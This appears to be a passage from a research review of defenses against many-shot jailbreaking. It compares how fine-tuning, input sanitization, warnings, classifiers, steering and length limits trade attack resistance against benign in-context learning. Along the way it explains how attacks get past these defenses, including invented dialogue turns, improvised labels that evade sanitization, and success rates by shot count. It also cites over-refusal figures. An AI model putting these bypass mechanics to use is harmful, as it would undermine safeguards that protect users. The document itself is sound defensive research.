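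It is also not entirely certain which long-document benchmark Chen and colleagues used. The main text and results table refer to LongBench v2, but the appendix describes a benchmark called LongBench and cites the paper that introduced MT-Bench. The original LongBench is a different test, with shorter documents and different scoring methods. If they used it, a score of 27.0 would not be close to guessing. The mismatch is probably an error in the appendix, since the main text clearly refers to the second version.

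On LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues measured 30.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 27.0% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Chen and colleagues report the reverse, 27.0% for Llama and 30.0% for Qwen. Different settings could explain this, but so could a mix-up between the two models.

They also report 26.5% for Llama with the In-Context Defense, which is impossible if each of the 503 answers is marked either right or wrong, because 133 correct answers give 26.4% and 134 give 26.6%. They may have averaged several runs, or used an alternative method from the LongBench v2 paper that gives a quarter of a mark when the model fails to choose an option. They describe their scores only as the standard ones for each benchmark.

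The comparison covers 18 combinations of model and defense on seven benchmarks, and all 126 scores with a defense are lower than the matching scores without one. This is surprising because random variation would normally produce some gains, especially when the reported losses are as small as 0.1 or 0.2 points. Testing on the same questions reduces the variation, but adding text to a prompt should still turn some wrong answers into right ones. Without results for each question, readers can't tell how this pattern arose.

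The undefended Llama scores on GSM8K, GPQA (science questions) and MT-Bench are 78.1, 29.5 and 7.1. After rounding, these match the scores Yan and colleagues reported in their MUSE paper for the earlier Llama 3 8B Instruct (78.14, 29.46 and 7.14). Chen and colleagues seem to have followed the same procedure, because their appendix describes these benchmarks in almost the same words, but two different models would not usually get the same three scores. If the undefended and defended scores came from different models, the gap between them would not measure the effect of a defense.

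The attack results have a similar problem. The main table gives Qwen an undefended attack success rate of 39.5% at 32 shots. In a later experiment with longer attacks, Chen and colleagues report that the rate rose steadily from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. For Llama, the main table gives a rate of 63.5% at 32 shots, but in the later experiment 63.5% is the peak, reached at 64 shots.

If Qwen's true attack success rate at 32 shots was 22.0%, and MTSA's 16.5% also came from 32-shot attacks, MTSA reduced attack success by 5.5 points, rather than the 23 points the main table implies, for the same loss on the harmless benchmarks. SafeEnd would still have a large advantage, since its rate on Qwen stayed at or below about 3.5% at every length.

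### MTSA and MUSE in their own papers

The papers that introduced MTSA and MUSE report smaller losses than Chen and colleagues do in their later comparison. The MUSE paper and the later comparison both test MUSE on three of the same benchmarks, and the table shows how the scores changed after training. The Llama results are for Llama 3 8B in the MUSE paper and Llama 3.1 8B in the later comparison. MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

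| Model and benchmark | Yan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | +0.3 | −2.3 |
| Llama, GPQA | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Llama, MT-Bench | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen, GPQA | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| Qwen, MT-Bench | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Some scores rose with MUSE and others fell, as one would expect if the true changes are small. Yan and colleagues conclude that MUSE caused no statistically significant decline. The most consistent change was on MT-Bench, where scores fell for all three models they tested. Llama's score fell by 0.43, which is about the smallest loss that Ackerman and Panickssery's MT-Bench test could have distinguished from chance.

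Guo and colleagues tested MTSA on two older models. After three rounds of training, Zephyr 7B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.76 to 6.78, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 5.64 to 5.57. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, fell by about 1 point. Chen and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 for both of their models.

MTSA's training data may partly explain its small losses. In each round, Guo and colleagues drew 600 harmful goals for the attacking model and 1,000 harmless prompts, and they rewarded the target for being helpful as well as safe. Chen and colleagues report training times of 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE, but not the data or settings. If they used fewer harmless prompts or trained for longer than the original researchers, their comparison would overstate the losses these methods necessarily cause.

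MTSA's effect on over-refusal is unclear from its own paper. In the main table, the share of harmless XSTest questions refused fell from 28.3% to 23.1% on Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% on Llama 2, but the discussion describes a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals. The increase may come from another set of harmless questions, but Guo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Neither paper includes a long-document benchmark or a benign learning curve, so the losses that Chen and colleagues found on Loong cannot be compared with the original results. Another group would need to repeat the test to establish whether the losses come from the methods or from how Chen and colleagues applied them.

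### Adversarial training and in-context learning

Research on adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks designed to defeat it, has a closer theoretical connection to in-context learning. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues studied attacks that add a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. They asked how long the training suffixes need to be to protect against longer ones.

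Their theory uses a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The attacker corrupts some of the pairs. The theory puts a limit on the model's error under attack, and that limit depends on

√M_test / M_train

where M_test and M_train are the numbers of corrupted examples during testing and training. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training attacks keeps the ratio the same. In experiments with real language models, Fu and colleagues found that attack success rose with the corresponding ratio of suffix lengths.

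If the same relation held for many-shot jailbreaking, developers could train on fairly short attacks, which would take less compute and might disturb the model less. It may not hold, because when Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 shots, the slope for harmful answers hardly changed. The two attacks also work differently, since an attacker optimises a suffix against the model but builds a many-shot attack from ordinary examples of a behaviour.

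The main findings of Fu and colleagues concern robustness, but their simplified model would also be convenient for measuring how much adversarial training harms benign in-context learning. Researchers could give it uncorrupted pairs and plot its prediction error against the number of pairs, before and after adversarial training. The upper limit on error under attack also applies to ordinary error if the attacker can leave the pairs unchanged, but it does not show whether adversarial training increased the ordinary error.

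## Defenses applied to the prompt or at run time, and their missing benign tests

A defense applied at run time leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it usually changes the text or activations from which the model has to learn a task, so it may still affect ordinary users. The researchers who tried input sanitization, warnings and activation steering against many-shot jailbreaking measured how well each one reduced attacks, but they did not plot a learning curve on benign tasks for any of them.

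### Sanitization alone and with fine-tuning

Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitization by assuming that an operator had removed the turn markers and that the attacker had replaced them with improvised labels. For each prompt, they chose the labels at random from a set of plausible ones. The table shows the percentage of the 100 replies per condition that the judges approved. The first number in each cell comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second from GPT-4 Turbo. The attacks had 48 shots, except on the third set of harmful requests, where they had 28.

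| Attack examples | No defense | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56 / 54 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79 / 78 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 99 |
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 27 / 46 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |

Sanitization alone was enough on all three sets of harmful requests. On the insults, most attacks still worked, or about half according to GPT-4. With only 4 shots, sanitization gave no clear protection against insults, since approval fell from 58% to 49% with one judge and rose from 58% to 60% with the other.

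The final question probably explains the difference. A harmful request can trigger a refusal by itself once the pattern set by the earlier examples weakens. In the insults set, the final question is an ordinary one about guitars or cooking, so the model has nothing to refuse and the examples have more influence over the reply.

Sanitization added little once the model had been fine-tuned. The largest improvement was 4 replies in 100, on the third set. The likelihood measurements are more sensitive and show a small additional benefit on three of the four sets. On the insults, the logarithm of the NLL of an insulting reply at 48 shots was 0.29 with sanitization, 0.36 with fine-tuning and 0.39 with both. On the first set of harmful requests, it was 0.03 with fine-tuning, with or without sanitization. An operator who has already fine-tuned a model therefore gains little from sanitization against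 attacks of this length, and that gain might not justify even a small loss for ordinary users.

### What sanitization does to benign examples

Ackerman and Panickssery say in their abstract that combining fine-tuning with input sanitization retains performance in benign in-context learning. However, all their benign tests compare the fine-tuned model with the original, without sanitization. Their finding that the two models perform comparably therefore supports the claim for fine-tuning alone, not for the combination.

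If a user types 40 examples into one message without the special markers, sanitization has nothing to remove, so it cannot harm in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery describe giving examples this way as the normal way for a user to teach a model a task.

Developers who reach a model through an API (an interface for software) often supply each example question as a user turn and each example answer as an assistant turn, and the operator's software adds the markers. An operator could leave these turns alone and strip only markers typed inside a message. This would not affect the developers' examples, but an attacker could supply an invented dialogue in the same way. Anil and colleagues note that the basic attack needs API access because consumer chat products don't let users insert an invented dialogue history. To block the attack, the operator would have to merge the supplied turns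 into plain text, which would also remove the markers from developers' harmless examples.

Suppose a developer supplies 40 customer messages as user turns and their category numbers as assistant turns. After merging, the model receives one block of text in which messages and numbers alternate. It has to infer which number belongs to which message, and the numbers no longer look like its own earlier answers. Losing that resemblance may matter more when the examples demonstrate a tone of voice, because chat models learn in training to treat assistant text as a record of how they behave and user text as something that could contain anything. The developer may also be at a disadvantage compared with the attacker in the experiment, who knew about the filter and added new labels.

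The insults are the closest available substitute for a benign test, since the model picks up a tone from examples and applies it to harmless questions. At 48 shots, the judges rejected 73% or 54% of the original model's replies when the examples had improvised labels, compared with 96% or 97% when they had real markers. The model could evidently still learn a tone from relabelled examples, but less reliably. A polite house style might be less affected, because the model has not been trained to avoid one.

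Sanitizing the prompt might impair benign in-context learning as much as it impairs the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model resisted sanitized attacks partly because it couldn't interpret the new labels. If so, it would have the same difficulty with harmless examples. A stronger model that interpreted the labels easily would avoid this loss but also lose much of the protection.

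Combining fine-tuning with sanitization could make the model ignore useful examples, even if each defense did little or no damage alone. If fine-tuning taught the model to ignore dialogue inside a single user message, sanitization that merges turns would put a developer's harmless dialogues into that format. Separate tests might show that fine-tuning does not harm the use of examples with real markers and that sanitization does little harm to the original model, but they would not reveal this combined effect.

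### Altered labels and the learning slope

Anil and colleagues varied their attacks by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". In tests on insults, each change moved the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope.

Ackerman and Panickssery say their results contradict this, because sanitization flattened the slope for harmful requests. But the two papers' slope results agree on insults, the only data on which Anil and colleagues tested altered labels. The slope there was −0.013 with both real and improvised markers.

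Even if benign examples also keep their slope when their markers change, a higher intercept would hurt users who have a limited number of examples. Suppose that NLL on a benign task follows C n^(−0.3) and that removing the markers raises C by 20%. A user would then need about 1.8 times as many examples to reach the same NLL, or 118 instead of 64. A company with 64 labelled messages may have no more to add, though an attacker may be able to generate the extra examples.

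The altered labels may also affect harmful and benign examples in opposite directions. They seemed to make Anil and colleagues' attacks more effective, possibly because the prompts no longer resembled the data used in safety training. Safety training does not suppress benign answers, so unfamiliar labels could make those answers less likely even while making insults more likely.

In another, more encouraging experiment, the same researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations at user and assistant labels over 1,000 conversations. This gave them a direction in activation space that separates the two roles. They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the new words shifted to match the correct roles. This happened even when the conversation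 began with the assistant, which initially led the model to confuse the roles.

If the same happens with benign examples, new labels would hurt performance mainly on prompts with only a few shots. But the experiment measured internal representations, not the quality of answers, and the new words still marked every turn, whereas merged text might have no labels at all.

### Warnings and refusal examples

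Anil and colleagues also tested two defenses that add text to the prompt, both on Claude 2.0. One puts 20 harmful questions with refusals before the user's text. The other puts a paragraph of warning before the user's text and a one-sentence reminder after it. On 205-shot attacks, the refusals reduced the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%.

With 256 test questions, the standard error of the 7-point reduction would be about 4.4 points for independent samples, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the refusals had a small effect at every attack length tested, which makes chance less likely. The main text says these attacks concerned deception, but the appendix says they covered all four categories of harmful request. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the four-category average of 59% in the paper's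 main results and well below the 73% for deception.

In their paper, Anil and colleagues leave the warnings' effect on capability to future work. In their public summary, they say they are still studying how much such techniques reduce usefulness, and they give no figures.

The wording of the warning might limit over-refusal. It tells the model that the next question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse, but also that the question may be harmless and that it should judge the intent carefully. The position of the reminder is more likely to cause problems for in-context learning, because it separates the last question from the answer. After "cheese: fromage", "bread: pain" and "milk:", the model would read a sentence about its principles before writing "lait". It might still write "lait", or it might comment on the request and break the format of the examples.

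The warnings may also have worked because of their position, since the refusal example that Chen and colleagues tested was far more effective after the question than before it. Anil and colleagues put their refusals only at the start, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of wording and position. If position is what matters, added text is most effective where it is also most likely to interrupt a benign pattern.

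Refusals at the start of the prompt could cause a different kind of loss. If there are 20 of them, they would outnumber a user's examples of a harmless task by 4 to 1 when the user supplies 5 examples, but would be only a tenth as numerous when the user supplies 200. Any interference might therefore be greatest in short prompts, and a benign test run only on prompts as long as the attacks would miss it.

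Refusal examples have had small effects on general benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that putting ten refusals in the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's scores by at most 1.1 points, but they did not test the warnings.

### Harmless examples added to every prompt

Zhang and colleagues measured a larger side effect when they added eight harmless examples to every prompt. They tested models that accept images and text, and averaged their scores across eight standard benchmarks.

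| Model | No added examples | Eight added examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.1 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 59.2 | 56.1 | 3.1 |

They attribute the losses to an overloaded context, but the images in the added examples may also have contributed. In a later comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, harmless examples lowered the average to 70.3 and refusal examples lowered it to 71.6. The harmless examples were paired with images optimized to attack the model, while the refusals had ordinary images. The distortion in the optimized images could account for much of the difference.

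The benchmark questions include no examples from the user, so these scores do not measure learning from examples. They do show that irrelevant examples can disturb an ordinary answer. In a many-shot prompt, the added examples would also compete with the user's own, and how much harm that would do is unknown.

To reduce the loss, Zhang and colleagues add examples only when a separate detector gives the prompt an intermediate risk score. Prompts with low scores go through unchanged, and the system can refuse those with high scores. With this method, the average score was 71.5, and one kind of image-based attack succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 38.1% when every prompt received the added examples.

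The effect on benign in-context learning would depend on how the detector scores a long list of harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 520 harmful inputs and 520 ordinary questions about images. If it gave long lists intermediate scores because they are unusual, it would change the prompts of the people who rely most on examples. The researchers also considered using the detector to delete suspicious examples, but decided against it because deletion could disrupt the prompt and make the model less useful, a loss they did not measure.

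### Classifiers that block prompts

A classifier can also protect a model by blocking requests it flags as harmful. How much this affects ordinary users depends on how often it blocks harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection.

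Those rates are for exam questions, and the rate for prompts containing dozens of examples could be very different. If a classifier judged each example separately, wrongly flagged 1.5% of them at random and blocked the whole prompt after a single flag, it would block 62% of harmless prompts with 64 examples. A classifier that reads the prompt as a whole might not behave this way, but its error rate on single questions would not show whether it did.

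The effect on the learning cost is easy to calculate if the blocked questions are no harder or easier than the rest. Let r(k) be the share of harmless prompts with k examples that the classifier blocks, and let A(k) be the model's accuracy without the classifier. Then

learning cost = r(k) × A(k) − r(0) × A(0).

Suppose accuracy rises from 40% with no examples to 80% with 64, and the classifier blocks 1.5% of prompts with no examples and 10% of those with 64. If blocked prompts count as wrong answers, accuracy falls by 0.6 points with no examples and by 8 points with 64. The gain from the examples therefore shrinks by 7.4 points, although the model's ability to learn has not changed. Developers could estimate this loss by running the classifier alone on a collection of harmless many-shot prompts.

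### Activation steering

Researchers directly reported damage to in-context processing for only one run-time method, activation steering. Ackerman and Panickssery wanted to use it to make the model attribute the misbehaving assistant's replies in an attack to the user, so that it might not follow their example.

They tried three vectors. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognizes its own writing, another from the difference between user and assistant markers, and the third from the difference between text inside each kind of marker. They added these at various layers and strengths, but every version that weakened the attack also disturbed normal in-context processing.

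They gave no scores and did not name the benign tasks that suffered, so the size of the loss is unknown. The result fits the idea that harmful and benign learning share circuits, but it has a narrower possible explanation. The vectors represented authorship, not harm, and a model also needs authorship information to follow a harmless conversation. A vector that represented harmful compliance might be more selective.

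The researchers next trained the model with the vectors in place, in case it had been treating them as noise. They also taught it exercises that required it to read the vectors, such as picking out the tokens labelled as the assistant's. The model learned that exercise perfectly, but the skill did not carry over to resisting attacks. None of these versions reliably did better than fine-tuning alone.

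### Limits on prompt length

A limit on prompt length inevitably removes benign examples too, so the harm to benign in-context learning depends on how low the limit has to be. The table gives some idea of this, using Anil and colleagues' results for how often attacks on Claude 2.0 succeeded in each category of harmful request.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
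|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |

To keep every category below 2%, operators would have had to allow no more than about 8 of these shots. But operators set limits in tokens, and harmful answers tend to be long. The longest attacks had 205 shots and took nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot, so 8 shots would take about 2,700 tokens. A limit of 2,700 tokens would leave room for about 60 of the short language examples that Honda and colleagues used, at roughly 45 tokens each.

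A limit of sixty examples would be plenty for many tasks, but it would not allow even one example for each of the 77 categories in Banking-77, and it is far below the 1,000 examples at which Bertsch and colleagues measured large gains in classification. The limit also would not protect against every attack, since about 8 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time.
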